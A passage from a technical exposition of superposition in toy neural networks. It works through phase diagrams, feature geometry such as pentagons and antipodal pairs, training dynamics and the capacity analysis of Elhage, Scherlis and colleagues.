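| Pentagon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Pentagon | 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
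| Pentagon | 1.38 | −0.29 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Two antipodal pairs, fifth feature dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 0.33 |

Without a bias, a pentagon with directions of length 1 is barely better than dropping a feature. With the bias and the longer directions, its loss is about a quarter as large. The readings are still distorted. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.40, and anything below 0.21 comes out as zero. Shi and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the decoder removes small interference but shrinks active signals. Elhage and colleagues found both adjustments in their trained pentagons, which had a slight negative bias and larger weights to compensate for it.

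### What training finds

In the simplest run, Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. With p = 1, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs and dropped only the least important. At p = 0.1, it represented all five as a pentagon.

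A larger run had 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last mattered about a thousandth as much as the first. Elhage and colleagues plotted the Gram matrix $W^\top W$, which for the linear network has ones in the first five places on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The biases are zero for those five features, and for each of the other 15 the bias equals the feature's average value. They also measured how much each feature shares its direction by adding up the squared projections of all the other features' directions onto it. The sum is zero for a feature with a dimension to itself. If it reaches 1, some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself.

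When p was 1, the ReLU network found the same solution as the linear one. As p decreased, superposition began among the less important features, which formed antipodal pairs, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At lower p, superposition spread to the more important features. In the sparsest runs, every represented feature shared its space with others, and positive interference and negative biases appeared. This fits the calculation above, because antipodal pairs need no bias and can hold only 2m features.

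A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions looked like a larger version of this one. Because there were more features, Elhage and colleagues made importance fall more slowly, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before.

### The phase diagrams

Many features change at once in these runs, so Elhage and colleagues set up smaller experiments to follow a single one. They trained networks with two features and one dimension. One feature had importance 1, and the other, the "extra" feature, had an importance I that ranged from 0.1 to 10. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01, using the same value for both features. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. They then plotted whether the extra feature was missing, had the dimension to itself, or shared it.

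They compared the plot with a calculation that considers only three solutions. W = [1, 0] drops the extra feature, W = [0, 1] drops the other one, and W = [1, −1] makes them an antipodal pair. The losses are easy to work out for the toy distribution. Dropping a feature and reporting its average costs its importance times its variance, p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair again fails only when both features are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the total cost is (1 + I)p²/6. When I is at most 1, the pair beats dropping the extra feature if

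$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I} .$$

For I above 1 the features swap roles, and 1/I replaces I in the formula.

| Importance of the extra feature | Sharing is best below p = | Best solution above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | drop the extra feature |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | drop the extra feature |
| 1 | 0.57 | drop either one |
| 2 | 0.44 | drop the other feature |
| 10 | 0.16 | drop the other feature |

Sparsity is necessary for sharing, then, but how much of it depends on how well matched the features are. An unequal pair is a bad deal because the important feature also suffers when both are active. (For features that can only be 0 or 1, the break-even point at equal importance was 1/3. It is higher here because the smaller of two random values is usually small, so collisions do less damage.)

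The formula also accounts for the order in which features start to share dimensions in the run with 20 features. If the network can use only antipodal pairs, the best way to add the sixth feature is to have it share the fifth's dimension. This lowers the loss once p is below 0.51. Adding the seventh feature, which means the fourth must also share a dimension, lowers the loss below 0.37, and the next two steps come at 0.24 and 0.14. The most important feature keeps its own dimension until p is about 0.07. Superposition therefore starts at the boundary between stored and dropped features and spreads to more important features as p falls.

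The calculation also shows why the change is abrupt. Each solution has its own loss curve, and the best solution changes where two curves cross. For I = 0.5, the curves cross at p = 0.44. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at this point, but its slope drops from 0.22 to 0.06, and the best weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change, since the strict sense requires an infinitely large system.

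"Toy Models of Superposition" repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, treating the third as the extra feature. The calculation now compared four options: drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Both the trained networks and the calculation again showed sharp boundaries between the options.

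The calculation left out solutions that put all three features in superposition, such as the equilateral triangle. For equally important features, the omission probably matters little. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the triangle's expected loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, always more than the p²/3 for an antipodal pair with the third feature on its own.

### McGrath's exact solution

Comparing a few hand-picked solutions can miss better ones. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss for every possible W in the case of two features and one dimension, ignoring the bias. To get ordinary integrals, he treated the zeros in the data as a separate spike of probability and replaced the ReLU by restricting each integral to the region where the ReLU's input is positive.

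McGrath's loss surfaces mostly have minima that resemble the three candidates, although the exact weights can differ. But when sparsity is low and both features are important, he found another solution with both weights close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. The features then point the same way, and the network stores only their sum. He called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

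When two features are merged, each reading is the average of their values, and for equally important features the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, because the network has to output zero for it, and an antipodal pair gives a loss of p²/3. At p = 1, the loss is 0.08 for merging and 0.33 for each alternative. Merging has the lowest loss of the three whenever p is above 4/7.

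The original network, however, has a bias, so it can output the average value of a dropped feature. This reduces the loss from dropping a feature to exactly the loss from merging. If the features differ in importance, dropping the less important one gives a lower loss than merging. So the extra regime seems to depend a good deal on the missing bias, and it may matter less in the full model.

In one of McGrath's examples, the minimum moves smoothly through weight space as sparsity changes, which he thinks explains a blurry patch in the phase diagram near the point where the three regions meet. But the switch between the antipodal and merged solutions appears to be discontinuous. Some settings have two minima, and near a phase change, training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points. It may then settle in the worse one, so a diagram of trained networks doesn't exactly match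 a diagram of the best solutions.

The sharpness gives Elhage and colleagues hope that, if superposition is a phase, there may be conditions under which a network has none at all instead of merely less. In the toy model, penalizing the size of the hidden activations is enough to get rid of superposition, but it raises the loss. They expect the increase to be large in real networks with a fixed number of neurons.

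### Larger networks and the limit on features

The phase diagrams cover two or three features. For large toy networks, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds a critical width at which the network goes from representing some of its features to representing all of them. Far below that width, the loss is proportional to the average number of active features, pd, as it would be if the network simply dropped its features. Far above it, the loss grows roughly with the square of pd and falls in proportion to 1/m. The two expressions are equal at a width of order

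$$pd \, \log(1/p) .$$

This has the same form as the width k log(d/k) that a sparse search needs, with pd active features in place of k. Elhage and colleagues apply the sparse-search result to their model, which gives an upper bound of $1/(p \log(1/p))$ features per dimension for any fixed p, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001. Adding features with the same p also adds active features, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width, even though exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions are available.

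### From storing features to computing with them

The toy network only has to reproduce its input, while layers in real networks compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model to output the absolute value of each feature, whose values now ranged from −1 to 1. This model has a ReLU in the hidden layer and separate input and output weights. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values.

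With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron served a single feature at p = 1 and at p = 0.3. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at p = 0.1, and by p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network was thus computing on features in superposition, and at intermediate sparsity the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

Some neurons dealt with interference by making it one-sided. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −1/2 for two features, and output weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature passes through at its normal strength, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. But the first feature leaks into the second's output with weight 4, while the second leaks into the first's with a weight of only 1/4 in absolute value. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the large leak would occur. This turns positive interference into negative interference, which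 the final ReLU removes.

### Replications and what may carry over

Several researchers reproduced the results soon after seeing a draft or the published paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic runs, both phase diagrams and one of the main plots of feature geometry. McGrath reproduced the basic runs and the phase diagrams, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic runs and some results on geometry and training. Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn separately confirmed the basic results. The replicators who commented on the draft wrote their own code from its description, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the findings.

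But all of them studied the same kind of toy model, and small changes to it can matter. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer (who also co-wrote the original paper) initialised and trained similar models in a way that gave every neuron a single meaning. In some limits this didn't seem to hurt performance. Their architecture had enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity, so the result doesn't show that a narrow layer can do without superposition.

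Elhage and colleagues were cautious about applying the toy model's results to real networks. They expected real networks to show superposition, a mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, and perhaps a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They were much less sure that the geometric arrangements, and the way these form during training, would carry over.

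The evidence for the toy model was that it agreed with earlier observations of neural networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. The model predicts more superposition for rarer features, and features in later layers are plausibly rarer, since a floppy ear is less common than an edge. In language models, the first layers of neurons are extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if those neurons distinguish rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German. These observations fit the model, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

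A stronger test would use the toy model to predict how much superposition a particular network has. That requires knowing how importance and sparsity vary across the network's features, and Elhage and colleagues listed how to estimate both as an open question. Some features must be very sparse, since language models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million words.

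## The arrangements that training reaches

Comparing the losses of finished arrangements shows which is best, but a network has to reach it from random weights. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the toy model, these steps effectively push features apart, often into regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

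### The push between two features

Take the one-active loss $L_1$ with equal importances and zero biases. Every integral over the active feature's value then contributes the same factor of 1/3, the average of $f^2$, so

$$3L_1 = \sum_i \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \left[\langle w_i, w_j \rangle\right]_+^2 ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is short for ReLU(x). Gradient descent moves $w_i$ against the derivative of the loss, which means in the direction

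$$4\left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right) w_i \;-\; 4 \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\langle w_i, w_j \rangle\right]_+ w_j .$$

The first term only changes the length of $w_i$, pulling it towards 1. The second term is the repulsion, which pushes $w_i$ in the direction $-w_j$ for each feature j that has a positive overlap with feature i, in proportion to that overlap. The push is zero when the angle between the two is 90 degrees or more. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would count too, and the second term would pull any pair at an obtuse angle back towards a right angle.

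Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of electrons on a sphere. If every represented feature has length 1 and the biases are zero, only the repulsion is left, and the network is packing points on a sphere with what they call a slightly unusual energy function. Electrons repel each other at any distance, and most strongly when they are close. By contrast, for two features of length 1 at an angle θ, the part of the push that turns one away from the other has size 4 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees and falls to zero at 0 and 90 degrees. Two features that point in exactly the same direction therefore don't separate, because the push only shortens them, but random starting weights make this very unlikely.

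### Five features in a plane

Five features in two dimensions must have some positive overlap, so some repulsion always remains. I calculated the losses below directly from the formula for $3L_1$; they are not published results. They are measured in units of the average squared value of one feature, so dropping a feature adds 1 to the loss.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, the sideways pushes on a feature from its two neighbours cancel, leaving a net inward push. There are ten ordered pairs of neighbours, each with an overlap of 0.31 and a loss of 0.0955, so the total loss is 0.95. As before, this is only slightly less than the loss for two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped, which is exactly 1.

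The inward push shortens the directions until the pull towards length 1 balances it. If all five have squared length s, the cost is

$$5(1-s)^2 + 0.955\,s^2 ,$$

which is lowest at s = 0.84. The directions have then shrunk by about 8% and the cost is 0.80. (Trained pentagons are longer than 1 instead, because of their negative bias.)

The pentagon is better by a fifth, but it isn't easy to reach from the two pairs. Suppose the fifth feature has a small direction $w_5$ somewhere between two of the others. The first term of the gradient lengthens it with a push of nearly $4w_5$. Its two neighbours are perpendicular and have length 1, so their pushes add up to exactly $-4w_5$, which cancels the first push and leaves a tiny inward remainder. The fifth feature therefore can't grow while the other four stay where they are. If the neighbours lean away at the same time, the loss does fall, but only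 by about the fourth power of the fifth feature's length, which at a length of 0.1 is 0.0001 out of a total loss of 1. Gradient descent could spend a long time in this flat region before any visible change.

### Measuring a share of a dimension

With more than three dimensions, nobody can look at the arrangement directly. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

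$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j \langle \hat{w}_i, w_j \rangle^2} ,$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. Three cases with directions of length 1 show how it works:

- In an antipodal pair, the squared overlaps are 1 with the feature itself and 1 with its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
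- In an equilateral triangle, the other two overlaps are −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a regular pentagon, two neighbours contribute 0.0955 each and the two features further away 0.6545 each, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. Scaling all the directions of a shape by the same factor leaves D unchanged, so each feature in a trained pentagon has D = 2/5 whatever its bias. The dimensionalities of all the features add up to at most m.

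Because D uses squared overlaps, a harmless negative overlap changes D as much as a harmful positive one of the same size. D therefore measures how much space a feature shares, but not how badly the sharing corrupts its reading.

### 400 features in 30 dimensions

For their main experiment on geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 independent, equally important features, and varied p. For each network, they first plotted the number of dimensions, 30, divided by the sum of the squared lengths $\|w_i\|^2$, which is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature.

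As features get sparser, the number of dimensions per feature falls, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the second plateau, which spans a wide range of sparsity, the network arranges its features in antipodal pairs. About 60 of the 400 features get half a dimension each, and the network drops the rest. According to Elhage and colleagues, the exact sizes hardly matter as long as there are many more features than dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features learned.

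Plotting D for each feature separately revealed more structure. Instead of spreading over all values between 0 and 1, the features cluster at a few fractions, and each fraction belongs to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D | Features that would fill 30 dimensions | Positive overlap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 | none |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 | none |
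| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 | none |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 | 0.31 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 | about 0.3 |

Each D in the table is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, because the features of a shape share its space equally. The first three shapes are simplices and produce no false readings when one feature is active. Pentagons and antiprisms have more than two features per dimension, so some of their features must overlap positively.

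There was no cluster at 1, although the average has a plateau there. Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are dense and equally important, nothing distinguishes the individual features from other directions in the input. The network can store any 30 perpendicular combinations of them equally well, so it ends up partly representing single features.

### Why the shapes sit at right angles to each other

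Each shape in the table fits in three dimensions or fewer, but the network had 30. It divided its space into small perpendicular subspaces, with one shape in each. Geometers call such a combination a tegum product.

The clusters are evidence for this. The Thomson solution for five points on an ordinary sphere is the triangular bipyramid, which would give each feature 3/5 of a dimension on average. Elhage and colleagues found clusters at 2/3 and 1/2 but none at 3/5. The bipyramid's triangle should give its three features 2/3 each, and the perpendicular antipodal pair should give its two features 1/2 each, which adds up to the three available dimensions (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3).

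The loss on inputs with one active feature can't explain the right angles on its own, because it is the same at 90 degrees as at any wider angle. When both features of a pair are active, though, an angle wider than 90 degrees raises the loss, because the negative overlap makes both readings too low. For features that don't need to share space, the total loss is therefore lowest at exactly 90 degrees.

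When features must overlap, concentrating the overlap on a few partners has an advantage. For example, a network could store 60 features in 30 dimensions as antipodal pairs, where each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with every other feature. It could instead spread the overlap evenly, giving each feature an overlap of about ±0.13 with each of the 59 others. The total squared overlap is the same in both arrangements, and so is D, at 1/2. But a paired feature is misread only when its partner is also active, while under even spreading almost every active feature disturbs almost every reading. Elhage and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for the blocks, since many features interfering at once could be very harmful to the model.

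There is also a theorem that derives blocks from the dimensionalities alone. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, at 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity. In nearly all of them the dimensionalities added up to approximately m, the maximum. They then proved what follows if the sum is exactly m. The argument uses the m × m matrix $F = WW^\top$, which records how much feature weight lies along each direction of activation space:

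1. For each feature, define a second score $\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$, where $F^{+}$ is the inverse of F (or the pseudoinverse, if F has no inverse). These scores always add up to the rank of W, which is m here.
2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $D_i \leq \ell_i$ for every feature. If the dimensionalities also add up to m, each $D_i$ must equal its $\ell_i$.
3. Equality holds only if F maps $w_i$ to a multiple λ of itself. Since F is symmetric, features with different values of λ are perpendicular.
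4. The features that share a value of λ form a tight frame in their own block, and each has $D_i = \|w_i\|^2/\lambda$.

For features of length 1, λ is the number of features per dimension, so blocks with different densities have to be perpendicular. A triangle, with λ = 3/2, can't overlap with an antipodal pair, with λ = 2. But the theorem doesn't explain why 30 antipodal pairs should be perpendicular to one another, because they all have the same λ. The arrangement with overlaps of ±0.13 would also satisfy it. Ivanov and colleagues obtain a unique shape, the simplex, only for a block with one more feature than it has dimensions. Explaining why the shapes are small therefore requires the argument about features that are active together.

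### Making one feature rarer

In real data some features are much more common than others. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case of unequal frequencies with five features in two dimensions. When all five had p = 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed how often one feature was active. When it became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved toward it and the pentagon stretched. Below some frequency the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature at zero.

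According to the repulsion formula, the shape stretches because a more frequent feature pushes its neighbours harder. False readings between two features occur when either is active, so the strength of the push between them depends on the sum of their frequencies.

The collapse is abrupt because both arrangements can be stable at once. Suppose the odd feature is q times as frequent as each of the others, and training starts from two antipodal pairs with the odd feature's direction w very short. With zero biases, the push that lengthens w is now $4qw$ and the repulsion from its neighbours is $-2(1+q)w$, so the net push is $2(q-1)w$. If q is below 1, w shrinks back to zero, even when a pentagon would have a lower loss.

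A rough estimate of the crossover counts only inputs with one active feature. With the best length and bias, the regular pentagon has a total loss of 0.24, or about 0.047 for each feature's active inputs. If one feature becomes rarer, with frequency q relative to the others, and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 0.19 + 0.047q. Dropping that feature instead gives a loss of q. Dropping it can therefore be better only if it is less than about a fifth as frequent as the others, and a stretched pentagon would remain better down to a slightly lower frequency. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the loss curves of the two shapes cross, which makes this a first-order phase change like those in the diagrams for two and three features.

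They conclude that unequal features may, at least in some cases, produce deformed versions of the regular shapes, with occasional jumps from one to another, but say they are far from a full theory of this. *Emergent phases of superposition* finds the same preference for common features at a much larger scale. In networks with 10,000 features whose frequencies follow a power law, more frequent features take up more space and are more likely to get a direction when there isn't enough room for all of them.

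### Jumps during training

Features can reach their final arrangement through sudden jumps during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of every feature while training one large toy network, whose features all ended in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places, rather than drifting to the final value of 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. McGrath suggested that the jumps could be solutions moving between minima of the loss, since he had found two minima in some of his loss surfaces.

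Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent six features in three dimensions, where the whole process is visible. The features came in two sets of three, and those in a set were always active on the same inputs. Learning went through distinct stages, each with its own geometric transformation and section of the loss curve. The network first found a linear solution like that of principal component analysis and only later moved to a better nonlinear one. It ended with an octahedron in which every antipodal pair joined features from different sets. The three features within a set were therefore perpendicular and didn't interfere, although they always occurred together. In some runs the features first formed an antiprism, and in others they went directly into antipodal pairs, presumably depending on which shape was closest.

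The first big reorganisation can come early in training. In *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), a toy network had six features in two dimensions, and each feature was active on one input in a thousand. The network went through its main transition at about step 250 of 20,000.

### From squares to pentagons, but not to hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau and colleagues, studies these transitions more systematically. They used their formula for the one-active case to prove that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Training slows when a network comes close to one of these points, so the loss curve flattens into a plateau.

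Their formula includes the biases, which affect the choice of best polygon. The table compares ways of storing six features in a plane. The first column of losses is calculated directly, with zero biases and the best lengths. The second follows from the exact loss, converted to the same unit, so each dropped feature still adds 1.

| Arrangement of six features | Cost without bias | Cost with the best bias | Best length | Best bias |
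|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, two features dropped | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.17 | −0.28 |
| Hexagon | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.32 | −0.62 |

With biases, a hexagon is clearly better than a pentagon or two antipodal pairs, but without them it is no better than the pairs. A negative bias removes small false readings and the repulsion that goes with them. Features in the pentagon therefore stop repelling each other once they are 78 degrees apart, instead of 90, and features in the hexagon stop at 69 degrees.

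Chen and colleagues then trained networks on 1,000 samples, starting close to a square of two antipodal pairs. They chose this start to make transitions easier to observe, but most of their 30 random seeds still produced none. The transitions that did occur led from one classified critical point to another. In some runs, some corners of the square had biases so negative that their readings were always zero, and features the network had dropped replaced them. In other runs, the square became a pentagon.

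None of the runs went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is about 30% lower. To find out what an ideal learner would do, Chen and colleagues also studied the Bayesian posterior, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits n samples and on a prior. For each arrangement, the theory predicts a score of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n + c ,$$

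and the arrangement with the lowest score gets most of the probability. L is the loss per sample, c is a constant, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. In simple cases λ is half the number of independent ways to change the weights that raise the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon fixes three more numbers, the two coordinates of the sixth direction and its bias. With few samples the simpler pentagon wins, and with many the hexagon's lower loss decides. The formula puts the switch at 601 samples, and in their sampling experiments it happened between 600 and 700.

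At 1,000 samples, the hexagon was the more probable solution, but gradient descent didn't find it. Chen and colleagues note that the transition may still be possible in training, with a low probability per step. They conjecture that every jump in training, by contrast, does have a counterpart in the posterior, where loss falls and complexity rises. The observed jumps mostly fit this conjecture, but the analysis was inconclusive for the ones that would occur at very small sample sizes. *Dead-Direction Signatures* reports an estimate of λ that fell by a factor of 3.3 across its main transition. That result isn't directly comparable with the rise in complexity, though it looks like the opposite, because the paper compares the state after the transition with random initial weights, not with an earlier plateau.

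### How general the shapes are

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure they found seems "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is at least partly specific to the toy model. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing independently replicated both the clusters of dimensionalities and the jumps, so the shapes are a real property of that model, but whether other networks form them is uncertain.

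Even in the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions very hard to optimise, much harder than those with three. To get clean results for the stretched pentagon, they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The published figures therefore show good solutions, and a single training run may well end in a worse one, as the missing hexagons suggest. Real networks are trained in one long run, usually with thousands of dimensions, and it's unclear whether that makes bad arrangements more or less likely.

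In a comment on the paper, two of its authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, report after a brief investigation that the shapes often come out cleaner when more features compete for the available dimensions, especially if the features are very sparse, and that longer training also seems to help. The form of the repulsion may explain why the number of features matters. With at most 2m features, all of them can reach angles of 90 degrees or more, and the one-active loss then stops pushing them apart. After that, only inputs with several active features can make the arrangement more regular, and these are rare when features are very sparse. With more than 2m features, some pairs keep repelling each other. Ivanov and colleagues likewise found the loosest arrangements at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several blocks.

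Other changes to the set-up also remove the small shapes. Shi and colleagues mention a model with a quadratic activation in place of the ReLU, which favours one large block of overlapping features instead of the ReLU model's small polytopes. Large networks with many active features may not form the shapes either. *Emergent phases of superposition* considers 10,000 features, with 50 active on average, and treats their overlaps as random, with the typical size that the Welch bound allows. Interference then behaves like random noise added to each reading. This approximation contains no polygons or polytopes, yet it predicts the number of represented features and the loss of trained networks well. There could still be some perpendicular blocks among the 10,000 directions, since the comparison covers totals rather than individual features. But the result fits the paper's introduction, which associates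 specific shapes with networks that have few dimensions and few active features, and statistical descriptions with large networks.

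## How dimensions are divided, and sharing without scarcity

In the toy models so far, features share dimensions because there are too few for all of them. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out which features share in that situation and how much of a dimension each one gets. Other researchers then found that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them, because of how training starts and proceeds.

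### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues call a feature's fraction of a dimension its capacity, $C_i$, which is the same quantity as the feature dimensionality $D_i$. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, they also interpret $C_i$ as the share of feature i's variance that its linear reading explains. That share was 1/2 for two features on one line.

The capacities add up to at most m, because no feature's capacity exceeds its score $\ell_i$, and the scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. The theorem about perpendicular blocks relies on the same reasoning. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved the limit on total capacity in 2022, along with the block structure that arises when the capacities add up to exactly m.

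The network therefore has a capacity budget of m to divide among d features. Suppose extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and two features both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1. If a little more capacity would lower the loss more for the first feature than for the second, moving some from the second to the first lowers the total loss. So at the best allocation, the marginal benefit of capacity must be equal for all features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1.

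Only features with a capacity of 0 or 1 can be exceptions to this rule. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still at or above the common level when its capacity reaches 1. The network drops a feature if its marginal benefit is below the common level even at zero capacity. The argument works for any loss and any definition of capacity, provided that more capacity never increases the loss and that each permitted division can be achieved by some set of directions.

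Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. With increasing returns, giving one feature full capacity helps more than giving two features half each, so every feature's capacity is 0 or 1.

### The fourth-moment condition

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a network with m neurons that square their inputs. Its task is to compute a single number from the features, and its output is the sum of the squared neurons plus a bias:

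$$y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2 , \qquad \hat{y} = \|Wf\|^2 + b .$$

The coefficient $v_i$ acts as the importance, although here it appears in the target rather than the loss. When $\|Wf\|^2$ is expanded, each square $f_i^2$ has coefficient $\|w_i\|^2$, and each product $f_i f_j$ has coefficient $2\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$. The target contains no such products, so the product terms are interference.

Let the features be independent with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment $\kappa = \mathrm{E}[f_i^4]$. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

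$$L = (\kappa - 1) \sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 .$$

The factor κ − 1 is the variance of $f_i^2$. The product of two different features has variance 1 whatever κ is, so a higher fourth moment increases the loss from getting a feature wrong but not the loss from interference.

Sparse features have a high fourth moment. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, its nonzero values must have variance 1/p for the overall variance to be 1. Its fourth moment is then the kurtosis of the nonzero values (their fourth moment divided by their squared variance) times 1/p. For values spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/5, which gives

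$$\kappa = \frac{9}{5p} .$$

At p = 0.05, κ is 36. Suppose only one neuron is available for two features with v = 1. Dropping one feature gives a loss of κ − 1 = 35, while sharing the neuron equally, with the best lengths, gives a loss of about 3.8. If the features are active on every input, κ is 1.8, and dropping one gives a loss of 0.8, compared with 1.14 for sharing.

The break-even point is κ = 3, the fourth moment of a Gaussian variable. To show this, Scherlis and colleagues rewrote the interference in terms of capacity. The squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to $\|w_i\|^4(1/C_i - 1)$, so each feature's contribution to the loss depends only on its own length and capacity. The marginal benefit of capacity is then $2\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i = \|w_i\|^2 / C_i$. Choosing the best length for each capacity gives

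$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\kappa - 1)\, v_i}{(\kappa - 3)\, C_i + 2} .$$

As $C_i$ goes from 0 to 1, this expression goes from $(\kappa-1)v_i/2$ to $v_i$. If κ is above 3, it falls, so returns diminish and features share dimensions. Below 3, the network gives a full dimension to each of the m features with the largest $v_i$ and drops the rest. At exactly 3, equally important features can divide the dimensions in any way without changing the loss.

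For evenly spread values, κ exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If the nonzero values all have the same magnitude, κ is 1/p, so the threshold is 1/3. These thresholds are close to the 0.57 and 1/3 for two equally important features on one line with a ReLU, even though that network had a different task and its features were never negative.

When κ is above 3, all sharing features have the same λ, and its value follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. A feature shares if λ lies between $v_i$ and $(\kappa-1)v_i/2$. Scherlis and colleagues solve the case in which one feature has importance V and all the others have importance 1. For six features and three neurons, with evenly spread values, their formulas give these boundaries:

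| p | κ | V below which the network drops the feature | V above which it gets its own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

At p = 0.6, the feature goes directly from being dropped to having its own dimension as V rises past 1. When features are sparser, its capacity rises gradually between the two boundaries. The upper boundary never exceeds (d − 1)/(m − 1) = 2.5, so in this model a sufficiently important feature always gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are.

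### One large block instead of many small ones

The theorem about perpendicular blocks separates features only if their values of λ differ. In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions have the same λ, so they can form one large block with no particular shape. The 2022 ReLU model has many small blocks instead.

Scherlis and colleagues explain the difference by the constraints each arrangement imposes. Within a single block, features can divide the dimensions in any proportion, but the squared length of each feature's direction must be proportional to its capacity. With many small blocks, the lengths can vary more freely because each block has its own scale, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number. The quadratic loss already favours squared lengths proportional to capacity, so a large block's restriction on lengths does no harm there, but it may be harmful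 in the ReLU model.

Small blocks are better for interpretability because, with a suitable choice of axes, each neuron responds to only a few features. In a large block, every neuron responds to many features regardless of the axes chosen.

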